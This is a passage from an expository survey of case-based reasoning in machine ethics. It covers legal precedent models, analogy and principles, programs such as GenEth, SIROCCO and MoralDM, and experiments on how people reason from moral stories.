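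When every possible decision contradicts some precedent, Canavotto suggests comparing decisions by counting their defeaters and supporters. One decision is better than another if it has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. In her example, there are three possible decisions for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. Each decision for the plaintiff has one defeater and at least as many supporters as the decision for the defendant, which has two defeaters. She concludes that it is reasonable to decide for the plaintiff.

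Counting cases works best if each one is an independent judgement. If Jo approves ten nearly identical requests in a week, those approvals will outnumber one decision that Jack thought about for an hour. Canavotto leaves open what to do when each side has some decisions that are better than some of the other side's.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a decision is right. If medics in every past case treated officers before privates, the case base is consistent, and it may require the robot to do the same.

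### Reinterpreting the reason

The reason model differs from the result model only because it relies on the court's stated reason. Later courts sometimes avoid following a precedent by reading its reason more narrowly than the earlier court stated it, which threatens this difference. Mullins (2026) examines this practice in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*.

His example concerns animals on aircraft. An airline refuses to carry a passenger's dog, which is a safety or hygiene risk. Because the dog is her assistance animal, a court rules that the airline discriminated against her. The dog was also on a leash, but the court didn't rely on that. Later, another passenger has an assistance dog that poses a similar risk and isn't on a leash. On the reason model, this passenger must win. The new court can avoid that result by announcing that the real reason in the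 earlier case was that the dog was an assistance animal *and* on a leash, so that the precedent no longer applies.

Mullins proves that if courts may add factors to the reason for a precedent without restriction, the reason model collapses into the result model. A court can keep adding factors until the reason for each precedent includes every fact that favoured the winner. The precedent then binds only when all those facts are present again and there is no new fact on the other side, which is the *a fortiori* condition. The earlier court's wording would have no binding force of its own.

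Horty answers that this practice is a way of overruling a precedent and shouldn't count as distinguishing it. The two have opposite effects on the ranking. When the robot distinguished Jo's decision on Wednesday, it kept all her rankings and added some of its own. If it had reinterpreted her reason on Tuesday as "folded clothes and made bed", it would have deleted her ranking of folded clothes above inattention.

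Mullins agrees that reinterpretation is a kind of overruling, but a limited one, because the court must keep the original outcome and can add only facts that were present in the original case. He also thinks other cases can make reinterpretation harder. Suppose another court ruled for a passenger because her dog was an assistance animal, and that dog had a separate ticket but no leash. "Assistance animal and on a leash" cannot be the reason for that decision, because the dog was not on a leash. A court that reinterprets one case and leaves the other alone will look unprincipled, although Mullins is inclined to think the model should still formally allow it.

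The objection is weaker for a robot than for a court, because a designer can let the parents edit reasons and not the childminder. But a related problem arises earlier, when somebody records the reason. When Jo said "Because you folded your clothes", she may have been tired and meant that Emma had generally made an effort. A robot that treats the remark as a complete statement will give Max ice cream on Tuesday for a reason Jo never held. It would be safer for the robot to ask Jo, before it stores the case, whether folding the clothes would have been enough on its own.

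### Intermediate factors

People often reason in steps, from basic facts to intermediate factors to a verdict. In Canavotto and Horty's example, Jack and Jo treat folding clothes and making the bed as signs of a tidy room, and a tidy room as good behaviour at home. They treat inattention and interrupting the teacher as signs of misbehaviour at school. The intermediate factors here are "tidied the room" and "misbehaved at school".

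Emma folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she also threw her toys and was inattentive. Jo reasons that Emma behaved at home and misbehaved at school, and that behaviour at home matters more, so Emma gets ice cream. Max, who made his bed but interrupted his teacher, then asks Jack for ice cream. The two cases have no basic factors in common. If only basic factors count, Jack may say yes or no. If intermediate factors count too, he must say yes, because Max also behaved at home and misbehaved at school.

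Bench-Capon argues that only the basic factors and the main legal issues should bind a court. In his view, intermediate factors are not part of the law, because the researchers who build legal databases introduced them to describe how judges reason. Canavotto and Horty accept that he may be right about the legal databases he discusses, but reply that in other areas, such as family life, people broadly agree on the intermediate steps, and that these steps explain why making the bed can stand in for folding clothes.

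Bench-Capon's stronger objection is that the same intermediate factor can be present to different degrees. Interrupting a teacher disturbs the whole class, whereas inattention mostly harms the child, so good behaviour at home might outweigh inattention but not interrupting. The family can rule this out only by deciding cases that compare the basic factors directly. Those precedents are then enough to decide new cases, so precedents about intermediate factors are no longer needed for that purpose. He still regards them as valuable for explaining a decision.

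The two sides also disagree about a case in which using only basic factors seems to give the wrong result. Emma has folded her clothes, been inattentive and handed in her homework. Jo reasons that the homework makes up for the inattention, so nothing counts against Emma, and that she has earned ice cream by behaving at home. Without the intermediate steps, Canavotto and Horty's method records only that folding clothes outweighed inattention. The simplified precedent therefore requires Jack to give ice cream to Max, who has folded his clothes and been inattentive but has *not* handed in his homework.

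Bench-Capon proposes recording the reason as "folded clothes and handed in homework". Canavotto and Horty object that homework isn't a reason for a treat, since parents expect it. They call it an enabler, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's term for something that allows a reason to support a conclusion without being a reason itself. Bench-Capon answers that the distinction makes no logical difference, because "if she did her homework, then folding her clothes earns ice cream" is equivalent to "folding her clothes and doing her homework earns ice cream".

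He is right about the equivalence, but the distinction can still affect what a robot does. If homework is listed as a favourable factor, the standard reason model may let the robot grant ice cream for homework alone, which Jack and Jo would not want. Similarly, in the medic's case, Adams's danger can count as a reason to give him a health pack only because the pack would save him.

In the medic case, the dispute is over how widely a precedent applies. The lifeguard's swimmer was going under and Adams is bleeding, so the two rescues share no basic factor about danger. An intermediate factor such as "is in greater danger" connects them, but it applies equally to a swimmer with one minute to live and a soldier with an hour. A reasonable compromise would be to let basic factors bind the robot and use intermediate factors only for suggestions, unless whoever decided the precedent gave the reason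 in those general terms.

### The order of the cases

Early decisions constrain later ones, so the same requests can receive different answers if they are decided in a different order. Suppose Emma has three factors in her favour and two against, while Max has only one of those three in his favour and the same two against. A parent who goes by the overall balance would say yes to Emma and no to Max.

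| Who asks first | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Emma | Yes, citing only the factor she shares with Max | Max must get a yes, with one factor for and two against |
| Max | No, citing both factors against | Emma may get a yes, citing all three factors for |

The parent's values and the facts are the same in both rows. When Emma asks first, one favourable factor seems a good enough reason to give, because nobody is thinking about Max. When Max asks first, the parent has to consider whether that factor is enough by itself.

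If the parent cites all three of Emma's favourable factors, Max's request remains open whoever asks first. However, citing every factor weakens each precedent, which then binds only *a fortiori*. It also doesn't stop the order of decisions from mattering when two parents disagree. Suppose both children's requests have the same single factor in favour and the same single factor against, and Jo would approve while Jack would refuse. Whichever parent answers first settles the matter for both children, even on the result model.

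A defender can reply that a family with two sets of values needs a way to reach one policy, and that letting the first person who faces a question answer it is at least workable. Parents can also overrule a decision they regret. That is a weaker safeguard if thousands of robots share a case base, because one hasty reason could bind all of them before anyone notices. The designers could reduce this risk by having people decide a batch of varied cases and settle their disagreements before any of them becomes binding.

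### Lists of factors and relational structure

The reason model and structure mapping fail in different situations. When a scan showed that the health pack could not save Adams, the Structure-Mapping Engine still projected the verdict from the motorway case. Under the reason model, that precedent no longer binds, because the paramedic's reason included the fact that the kit would save the driver, and nothing in the new case corresponds to that fact. A shared feature such as a beard also has no effect under the reason model unless someone lists it as a factor.

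Like Blass and Forbus's consistency check, this protection works only if the reviewers recorded that fact. Otherwise, the robot can depart from the precedent only if its list includes an opposing factor such as "treatment would be useless".

Designers can't always fill such gaps by treating the absence of a favourable factor as an opposing one, as Mullins shows. In a dispute over trade secrets, having bribed a rival's employee weakens a defendant's case, but not having bribed anyone doesn't strengthen it. A robot may also lack information. If it has no scan of Adams, it shouldn't conclude that treatment would be useless.

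Lists of factors are worst at representing who does what to whom. Suppose a designer describes the two restaurant stories only by their results, so that "saves nine" counts for acting and "kills one" counts against it. The two stories then have identical lists, and a precedent in which throwing the bomb onto the patio was judged acceptable requires the robot to throw a guest onto the bomb. The designer can prevent this by adding the factor "uses a person as a means", but has to foresee the need for it. A language model could help to extract factors from a story, though someone would still have to decide which ones count.

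Even "Adams would die sooner than Baker" is awkward as a factor, since it favours Adams only because of his place in the comparison. If the first casualty would die sooner in the precedent but the second would die sooner in the new case, a plain list of factors doesn't show that the same reason now favours the other person. Structure mapping handles this easily because it pairs people by their roles.

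The basic model also handles quantities poorly, because a factor is either present or absent. The factor "many people would die" could describe both the 100 and the 1,000 in the convoy story. Researchers have extended the reason model to ordered values, called dimensions, but the extensions are more complicated.

A robot could use the two methods together. Structure mapping would find the motorway case and pair the driver with Adams. The robot would then use that pairing to list the factors for and against treating Adams, and check whether the paramedic's reason is present and whether Baker has any opposing factor that the passenger lacked. The robot follows the precedent if it binds. Otherwise, the robot can still treat the precedent as a suggestion, and its explanation should make clear that it had a choice.

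## Whether an analogy needs a general principle

Structure mapping and the reason model both rely on a person to decide which facts belong in the description of a case. Some legal theorists see a serious problem here. A person who can tell which facts matter must already have a principle, they argue, and then she doesn't need the past case. Take the paramedic who treated the driver at the motorway crash, and the robot with one health pack:

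1. The two cases are alike in some ways and unlike in others, as any two cases are.
2. Only relevant likenesses support the same verdict. It matters that the driver and Adams were both in more urgent danger, but not that the passenger and Adams both had beards.
3. A general principle determines which likenesses are relevant. Here it might be "treat the person who would die sooner, if treatment would save them".
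4. Anyone who has this principle can deduce from the facts about Adams and Baker that the robot should treat Adams.
5. The motorway case therefore does no work.

The legal theorist Larry Alexander, in *Bad Beginnings*, defends a version of this argument. He thinks a judge can justify a decision in only two ways, by moral reasoning or by deduction from an authoritative rule. An earlier court can bind later ones by laying down a rule, but then the later judges apply the rule and don't need to compare cases. The judge Richard Posner more bluntly called legal analogy "no kind of reasoning at all" (quoted by Larson in *Law's Enterprise*).

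### Does relevance require a principle?

The first two premises are hard to deny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, but like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery. Likeness therefore depends on the question. However, someone can know that the question is about weapons without having a principle that answers it, so the third premise needs more support.

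Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin rejected that premise in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the book that revived interest in casuistry. Both had worked with an American commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. Its members held very different religious and philosophical views, but they usually agreed about particular kinds of research. They disagreed mainly when they explained their reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people's confidence in such verdicts does not come from principles.

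A casuist starts with a clear case and moves to harder ones in small steps. For example, charging a hungry neighbour interest on a loan for food was once a clear case of usury. Putting money into a merchant's voyage also brought a profit, but the investor could lose everything if the ship sank. The casuist asks whether a new kind of loan is closer to the first case or the second. He uses general maxims, such as "do not profit from a neighbour's need", but treats them as presumptions that circumstances can override.

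The commission's example is weaker evidence than it seems that people can judge cases by analogy without a general principle. Each member may have deduced the verdict from her own principle, since different principles can lead to the same verdict in most cases. The history of usury is better evidence, because the casuists had to compare kinds of loan before they could say what was wrong with the bad ones.

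Jonathan Dancy's moral particularism is a more radical reply. He argues that the same fact can be a reason for an action in one situation and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole the book from a library. On this view, no principle could list the relevant facts in advance, because whether a fact is a reason for or against an action depends on the other facts.

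But this is also a problem for analogy. If urgency might count against treating Adams, the robot doesn't seem to learn anything from the motorway case. Dancy answers that a past case shows what importance a fact *can* have, and so what to look out for. An experienced medic can use that to judge whether urgency matters in the same way this time, but it is much less useful to a robot, which needs some method for making that judgement.

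The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy, has a less radical account, in which a plausible analogy must meet two conditions. The base case must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be transferred, and no critical difference can stop the same kind of connection from holding in the target case. The motorway case meets the first condition because the reviewers linked the driver's danger to their verdict. It meets the second until a scan shows that the pack cannot save Adams.

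In science, some analogies have come before any principle. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and noise. Points attracted the electrical fluid, so he predicted that they would attract lightning too. He couldn't have said which of the twelve similarities mattered, but his prediction was reasonable and correct.

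An analogy of this kind makes an idea worth investigating, so Franklin called for an experiment. No experiment will show the robot medic whether it ought to treat Adams, but it still has to act. Bartha's account explains how a moral analogy can deserve attention without a general principle, but not how much confidence a robot should have in the verdict.

### Can the verdict be deduced?

The fourth premise assumes that a principle, once found, settles the case. The principles people can state seldom settle a case, because they have exceptions, such as when a human medic is already running towards Adams with a second pack. In *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning*, the computer scientist Bruce McLaren similarly argues that ethical principles in general are too abstract to apply easily by formal deduction.

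Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, thinks courts can manage with quite modest principles. His term for what they need is an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree about a case, and perhaps about a low-level reason for the verdict, while disagreeing about the moral theory behind it. Alexander illustrates the idea with three English cases about lost property:

- A court let the finder keep banknotes from the floor of a shop.
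- A court gave the landowner two gold rings from the bottom of a pool.
- A court let the finder keep a brooch from a window frame in a house where the owner had never lived.

A libertarian and a utilitarian can agree that the brooch is more like the banknotes than the rings. Sunstein doesn't deny that this comparison involves a principle, perhaps about how much control the owner had over the place, but he thinks the two can use it without first settling their deeper disagreement. The objection still stands after this reply, but it is weaker, because people may notice such a modest principle only when they compare the three cases.

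### Finding a verdict and justifying it

Another of Sunstein's examples shows how this happens. A law bans dogs from restaurants but makes an exception for guide dogs. A police officer wants to take a drug-sniffing dog into an airport restaurant. If the exception exists to help disabled people, it doesn't cover the officer. If it exists because trained dogs behave well or because they are working, it might. Someone who read only the ban might never think of these reasons. According to Harvard's *Legal Reasoning*, comparing cases can bring several purposes to mind at once.

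Scott Brewer, another legal scholar, turned this into a procedure. As Alexander summarises it, a court that is unsure how to classify a new case proposes a rule that would sort the old cases correctly. It then checks whether the rule has a good rationale. If the rule and the rationale don't fit, the court adjusts one or both, then applies the rule to the new case. This last step is deduction, but the court has to compare the cases before it has a rule to apply.

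Alexander agrees that examples have a place in moral reasoning. People often test a principle against their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever they are less sure of, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. But he insists that legal analogy is different, because a judge has to accept other people's past decisions even if she thinks they were wrong. The judge also knows a past case only from the earlier court's opinion, which may leave out facts the court considered unimportant.

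Both differences matter for a robot. If its case base is fixed, the robot has to reason from any wrong decisions in it. A principle that fits a set of decisions that includes wrong ones is likely to be wrong too. A robot that could reject a precedent would be closer to reflective equilibrium, but it would need independent grounds for doing so.

Theorists still disagree about what justifies a verdict reached by analogy. Shecaira (2013) argues that the best moral and legal analogies rely, at least implicitly, on a principle. Lloyd Weinreb's *Legal Reason* (2005) defends analogy as a valid form of reasoning in its own right, based on a human capacity to recognise the general in the particular. Larson thinks the sceptics pay too much attention to deduction and too little to the arguments that supply its premises. In his view, legal analogy supplies those premises.

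Larson's position suits robots best, because people can at least write down and criticise a premise that came from comparing cases. Weinreb's position may depend on an ability that people use without being able to explain it. That would not help an engineer who has to build the ability into a robot, or a patient's family who want to know why the robot chose as it did.

### Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

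McLaren's Truth-Teller describes the important ethical and practical similarities and differences between two dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. His SIROCCO takes a dilemma from engineering ethics and retrieves past cases and principles that may be relevant to it.

In one of the engineering cases, a landlord's lawyer hires an engineer to inspect a block of flats whose tenants are suing over minor defects. The engineer finds structural damage that puts the tenants in immediate danger, and the lawyer tells him to keep it confidential. Under the engineers' code of ethics, he must protect the public and also respect his client's confidences. An ethics board of the American engineering profession decided that he should have told the tenants and the authorities.

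When the board explains a decision like this, it connects principles in the code to particular facts. SIROCCO uses those connections to predict which principles and past cases are relevant to a new problem. The code doesn't define "safety" exactly, but the growing list of situations in which the board has applied the word shows roughly what it covers. This is a practical answer to the objection's third premise. The program doesn't get the relevant facts from the principle, because the decided cases give the principle its content.

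Professional ethicists who graded Truth-Teller's comparisons found them reasonable on the whole, but rated human-written comparisons higher. McLaren tested SIROCCO in 2003 by comparing its suggestions with the principles and cases that the board had cited. SIROCCO did better than a search program that matched the full text of cases and a version of itself without the links between principles and facts. This is fairly good evidence that past cases help to find relevant considerations. Neither test could show whether past cases help to reach the right verdict, since neither program reaches one.

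### Extracting a principle from agreed cases

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson, by contrast, use cases to find a general principle. In work with Armen on an early program called MedEthEx, they looked at a type of medical dilemma in which three duties could combine in 18 ways. From four decided cases, the program produced a principle that covered the rest.

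Anderson and Anderson (2014) present a more general version in *GenEth*. An ethicist enters cases in which there is agreement about which of two actions is better, and scores each action on how far it satisfies or violates each duty. One set of cases is about whether a car should take control from its driver. In one, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, and the ethicists judged that the car should leave him in control.

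GenEth starts with a principle so loose that it ranks every action above every other. It then raises the required scores until the principle still accepts all the agreed verdicts but rejects their opposites, and it adds alternative clauses where a single one won't do. From six driving cases, it concluded that one action is preferable to another if at least one of these is true:

- It is better at keeping the car in its lane.
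- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing harm to people.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and at most one point worse at preventing harm.
- It is at most one point worse on each of four duties: keeping in lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm.

Under the fourth clause, the car should take over if the driver is speeding for no good reason. Under the third, it should not take over if the driver is speeding to hospital. A car with this principle can deduce what to do without consulting the six cases, which is consistent with the objection. But the cases were essential for finding the principle. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale.

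The principle can also rank each of two actions above the other. Suppose a driver swerves out of his lane to avoid a child, and the car could take control and hold the lane. The first clause ranks taking control above leaving the driver alone, because it keeps the car in its lane. The third clause ranks leaving him alone above taking control, because it saves the child. None of the six cases set lane-keeping against harm, so GenEth never had to compare them. Anderson and Anderson say that the principle doesn't cover everything and that more cases would refine it. But a car that had only the principle could not detect that this situation was missing.

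To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, medication reminders and patients who refuse treatment. The ethicists' answers matched the program's 123 times out of 140 (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. Excluding that ethicist, the answers matched 95 times out of 112 (85%). Because 60% of the questions came from the cases used to build the principles, much of the test measured whether other ethicists accepted the original verdicts rather than whether the principles worked in new situations.

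*Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, by Hooker and Kim, objects that the method depends on ethicists' intuitions. Irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and Hooker and Kim doubt that professionals do better than anyone else, although they admit that the research they cite mainly compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They also object that the method has no answer when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines from deciding such cases. They recommend keeping humans involved where people disagree about the ethics, in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, written with Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019). Hooker and Kim reply that a machine may have to choose anyway, since not choosing is also a choice. This is true of the medic with two bleeding soldiers.

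Their other criticism is less convincing. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 shareholders. They say the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to forbid this, although −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. But GenEth doesn't add up scores. One of its clauses could require that an action not seriously violate anyone's autonomy, however many people benefit. The Andersons chose this kind of principle partly because they had proved that simple weights cannot capture how duties interact.

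Hooker and Kim prefer to derive rules from the consistency of an agent's reasons. An ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting must assume that he can get away with it, but he couldn't if every driver in a hurry did the same. This test needs no past cases and explains well what is wrong with cheating. It is less clear that it would help the medic, because every medic could consistently follow either rule, treating the more urgent casualty or treating the one with better chances.

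### Learning how much each reason weighs

In *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit give reasons numerical weights but let other facts change them. In their example, your mother has given you a piece of cake and made you promise to eat it. Your hungry niece is sitting next to you, and you can either eat the cake or give it to her.

| Fact | Effect | Weight |
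|---|---|---|
| You promised to eat the cake | For eating it | 2 |
| You would enjoy it | For eating it | 2 |
| Your niece is hungry | For giving it to her | 3 |
| She would enjoy it | For giving it to her | 2 |
| She stole a toy earlier today | Against giving it to her | 3 |
| She sincerely regrets the theft | Weakens the reason about the theft | 2 |
| Your mother releases you from the promise | Cancels the reason about the promise | 3 |

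The promise now counts for nothing, so eating the cake scores 2. Your niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, so giving her the cake scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and you are required to give it to her. Small changes in the facts alter the verdict:

| Does your mother release you? | Does your niece regret the theft? | Eating | Giving | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 4 | Give |
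| No | Yes | 4 | 4 | Either |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Either |
| No | No | 4 | 2 | Eat |

This captures much of what Dancy noticed about the stolen book. A promise is normally a reason to act, but in this case it is not, and the model can represent this without a separate rule for every situation.

In the cake example, Alcaraz and colleagues chose the weights themselves. For larger problems, they estimate the weights from decided cases with a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with ten candidate lists of weights and scores each by how many decided cases it gets right. It keeps the better lists, swaps parts between some of them, and changes a weight at random. It repeats this for up to 100 generations.

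The researchers tested the method on 500 computer-generated cases with hidden weights. The algorithm learned from 200 of them and predicted which options were permissible in the other 300. It was right about 90% of the time with 50 relevant considerations and more than 80% of the time with 100. Accuracy stayed at 90% or above even when each training verdict had a 40% chance of being replaced by a random one.

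That result is less surprising given how much information was built into the program. When the researchers gave every consideration the same weight, so that nothing had been learned from cases, accuracy was still between 62% and 73%. Most of the success came from a diagram, which a person has to supply, showing which facts count for which option and which facts weaken or cancel others. The program learns from the cases how much each fact matters, but not which facts are relevant, and relevance was the point in dispute.

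The tolerance for mistakes may also be less reassuring in practice. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if the people who decided the cases shared a prejudice, their errors would not, and the algorithm would learn the prejudice as a weight. The test cases also came from the kind of model the algorithm was trying to recover, so the tests don't show whether human moral judgements fit such a model. Alcaraz and colleagues leave that question for future tests with real data.

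### Learning rules from criticism

A robot can also learn which facts are relevant if someone tells it each time it goes wrong. Baum and colleagues' package-carrying robot begins without any moral rules and learns them from a moral judge's criticism. If it ignores a drowning person, for example, the judge says that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning. The robot then adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them" and ranks it above any rules it had been acting on.

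Now suppose the robot faces the dilemma with one person drowning and another on the bridge. It has both rules but no ranking between them, so it chooses at random and waits. The judge gives the same criticism as before. The robot already has the rescue rule, so it adds only the ranking, which from then on puts rescuing before waiting.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first working version. Her robot learns how to deliver packages and carry out rescues through reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it for good results. The learned rules determine which of its duties apply. In initial tests the robot learned its rules from feedback and followed them. But the judge in these tests was a program with rules, so the tests show that the robot can pick up rules someone has already worked out,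 which is easier than learning from people who are unsure or disagree.

The method also generalises very quickly. After one criticism, it puts every rescue ahead of every person on the bridge, whether there is one person there or ten. Under the reason model, by contrast, a priority derived from a precedent covers only the opposing reasons that were present in that case. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person is arguably reasoning soundly. But in her scenario, people who fall into the water cannot get out by themselves, so the person the robot pushed may now be drowning instead.

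If a judge later criticises the robot for that, it should learn that waiting sometimes comes first. But the published procedure never removes old rankings when it adds new ones, so the robot would rank rescuing above waiting and waiting above rescuing. John Horty's logic of default rules doesn't allow this. If a program applied his definitions anyway, each rule would defeat the other, and the robot would have no duty to either person. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback for later work. An obvious repair would be to keep both cases and look for the difference between them, such as how long the drowning person had left. The robot would then be comparing cases again, because its rules were too simple.

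### What the objection leaves standing

The objection does show that a resemblance and a stored verdict are not enough to justify a decision. A robot that treats Adams because of the motorway case should be able to say how the cases are alike and why the likeness matters. None of the replies removes this requirement, and every program that reached verdicts had help in meeting it. For example, ethicists scored GenEth's duties, and the judge supplied the drowning robot-rescuer's reasons. Even SAGE, which merges similar cases into generalisations without hand-written rules, measures only how common a fact is.

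But the reason can be narrower than a principle and can have exceptions. "He would have died sooner, and the kit would save him" supports treating Adams unless something in his situation defeats that reason. When people cannot list the possible exceptions in advance, earlier cases are one of the few places to look for them. Deleting the cases once someone has extracted a rule, as the objection seems to permit, would remove the best way to discover that the rule is wrong.

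In some cases, the earlier decision does more than help people find a principle. Suppose a thief sells a stolen watch to someone who doesn't know it is stolen. Both the buyer and the original owner are innocent, and legal systems differ about which of them should keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the merits may be evenly balanced, so a court simply has to pick one. Once it has, fairness gives later courts a reason to decide the same way, which they would not have if the first decision had been a mistake.

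Two equally injured soldiers may be in the same position. If a hospital has decided that its robots should treat whichever patient they reach first, the next pair of patients can fairly expect the same. As Alexander could point out, this also relies on a principle, that like cases deserve like treatment. But nobody can deduce whom to treat from that principle without also knowing what the hospital decided last time.

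## Whether people settle moral questions by analogy

Dehghani presents MoralDM as a model of how people make moral decisions, not only as a program that makes them. For the model to be right, three things have to be true, and each needs different evidence:

- People judge new moral cases by using past ones.
- When they do, they align the relations in the two cases, as structure mapping predicts, and don't just react to an overall resemblance.
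- MoralDM, or some other program, does this in the same way as they do.

Trained people do reason from past cases. In Islamic law, jurists extend a ruling to a new case when the reason for the ruling applies there too. The Qur'an forbids wine, and jurists who take the reason to be that wine intoxicates conclude that the ban also covers nabidh, an alcoholic drink made from dates. According to Dehghani, jurists don't accept analogies based only on physical likeness. But this is a deliberate method that takes years to learn, so we can infer little from it about what a nurse or a soldier does when faced with a dilemma.

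### Three Iranian stories

Dehghani ran his experiments with stories that his participants already knew, so he never had to tell them the base case. He asked 199 Iranians to list moral and cultural stories, and chose three of the best known. All of them praise sacrifice:

- Pourya Vali, a famous wrestler, overhears his opponent's mother praying that her son will win and buy a house with the prize money. He loses on purpose.
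- Hossein, a boy in the Iran–Iraq war, blows himself up under a tank to stop an attack on a city.
- A farmer sets fire to his coat and stands on a railway line to warn a train about a landslide.

*The Role of Cultural Narratives in Moral Decision Making* (Dehghani, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2009) reported the results for the wrestler and the boy, and Dehghani's dissertation added those for the farmer. The participants were 364 students in Iran and 48 American undergraduates who didn't know the stories. They read new versions without the ending, said what the main character should do, and then named any story the new version reminded them of.

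One version of the wrestler's story changed only surface details. The sport was ping-pong, and the prize would pay for the opponent's wedding. Another kept the wrestling but changed the structure by having the mother want expensive clothes for herself. A third made both changes. The table shows the percentage of people who chose the sacrifice.

| Story | Group | Surface changed | Structure changed | Both changed |
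|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrestler | Iranians | 83 | 65 | 82 |
| | Americans | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Boy soldier | Iranians | 50 | 32 | 45 |
| | Americans | 33 | 17 | 25 |
| Farmer | Iranians | 83 | 56 | 47 |
| | Americans | 46 | 37 | 48 |

Dehghani predicted that Iranians would choose the sacrifice less often when the structure no longer matched the story they knew, and that Americans would not. In all three stories, significantly fewer Iranians chose the sacrifice when only the structure changed. The differences among the Americans were not significant.

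However, the structural changes also make the sacrifice less worthwhile. A mother who wants expensive clothes has a weaker claim than a son who needs a house. In the altered story about the boy, he can fetch his commander, who will order a strike on the tanks, so he doesn't need to die. Someone who had never heard of Hossein could notice these differences. The American group was meant to rule out this explanation, but it had only about 12 people for each version of the first two stories. Almost none of them would lose the match in any version, perhaps because they thought it broke the rules of the game, so the share choosing the sacrifice could hardly fall. For the boy soldier, that share fell by 16 points, nearly as much as the 18 points among Iranians. The farmer's story is better evidence, because the Iranian share was 36 points lower when both surface and structure changed than when only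 the surface did, while the American share hardly moved.

With the wrestler's story, 82% of Iranians still chose the sacrifice when both surface and structure changed, which Dehghani had not predicted. He suggests that this version reminded people of other stories that praise sacrifice, and many participants did name one. His explanation is plausible, but he offered it after seeing the result. Every Iranian child reads the same version of the farmer's story in the third year of school, so it has fewer competing stories, and the predicted drop did appear in that case.

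Of the Iranians who listed structural similarities to the wrestler's story, 92% chose the sacrifice. But they listed the similarities after choosing, and may have picked ones that fitted their choice. Comparing people who recalled the story with people who didn't is more informative. When only the surface changed, 66% recalled Pourya Vali, and about 83% of those chose to lose the match. The people who didn't recall him must have chosen to lose about as often, since 83% of the whole group did. They may have had another story in mind or simply admired sacrifice. In the matching version of the farmer's story, about 88% of those who recalled it chose the sacrifice, compared with about half of the few who didn't.

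Dehghani then gave MoralDM the three stories as precedents. It chose the sacrifice when only surface details had changed and the selfish option when the structure had changed. Without the stories, it always chose the selfish option. He counts these results as a match with the human results, but they match only in the direction of the differences. When the mother wanted clothes, 65% of Iranians still thought the wrestler should lose, while MoralDM chose that he should win. That answer is wrong by the standard Dehghani used in his other tests, which was agreement with the majority.

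### What people remember and what they infer

According to Blass and Forbus's summary of the research, surface similarity largely determines which past cases people recall, and structural similarity determines which of those they reason from. Responses to variants of the farmer's story show both effects. When Dehghani kept the railway, the lamp and the landslide but changed the structure, 98% of Iranian participants recalled the original story, but only 56% chose the sacrifice. When he kept the structure but replaced the train with a bus and the landslide with an earthquake, 88% recalled the original and 83% chose the sacrifice.

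Recall is usually far worse than this. In laboratory studies of problem solving, even after a short delay, people rarely think of a relevant earlier problem unless it looks like the new one. Dehghani attributes his high figures to how often Iranians hear these stories.

Experts are an exception, because they are more likely than novices to recall cases with the same structure. People who have previously compared two cases of the same kind are also an exception. Children also come to rely more on structure as they grow up. Dehghani describes an experiment by Narvaez and colleagues in which children and university students had to pick the story that most resembled a moral tale. Younger children were less likely to choose the story with the same moral theme. Narvaez took this as a reason to doubt that moral stories teach children morality. Dehghani replies that children may remember a story's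 surface details first and understand its structure later, after hearing it many times.

A robot that retrieves past cases the way people ordinarily do will therefore retrieve them only as well as a novice. It makes more sense to copy how people draw conclusions from cases, and to have the robot find comparisons for people to judge. A medic looking at two wounded soldiers might never think of the lifeguard, but can still judge the comparison when the robot presents it. But people will predict the robot's behaviour from the cases they remember themselves, so a robot with a better memory will sometimes surprise them.

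### How one verdict affects another

Some of the best evidence that people align the structure of two cases comes from a preprint by Pedersen, Moore and colleagues (2026), *Moralization by Analogy*. In two studies, with 292 and 234 people, they paired a morally neutral action with either an analogous immoral action or an unrelated immoral one. Participants judged the neutral action more harshly after the analogous one, but only if they thought the two actions were comparable and the immoral one was very wrong. Both groups had just read about something immoral, so a bad mood cannot explain the difference. However, people who already disliked the neutral action may have been readier to call it comparable.

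Most experiments on how judging one moral case affects judgments of another use the trolley problem. In the Switch version, a runaway train will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push version, the only way to save them is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the train's path. Most people approve of diverting the train and disapprove of pushing. Judging Push first makes people less favourable to Switch, but judging Switch first doesn't change their view of Push. A general wish to be consistent doesn't explain why the effect occurs in only one direction.

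Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain this by the causal structure of the cases:

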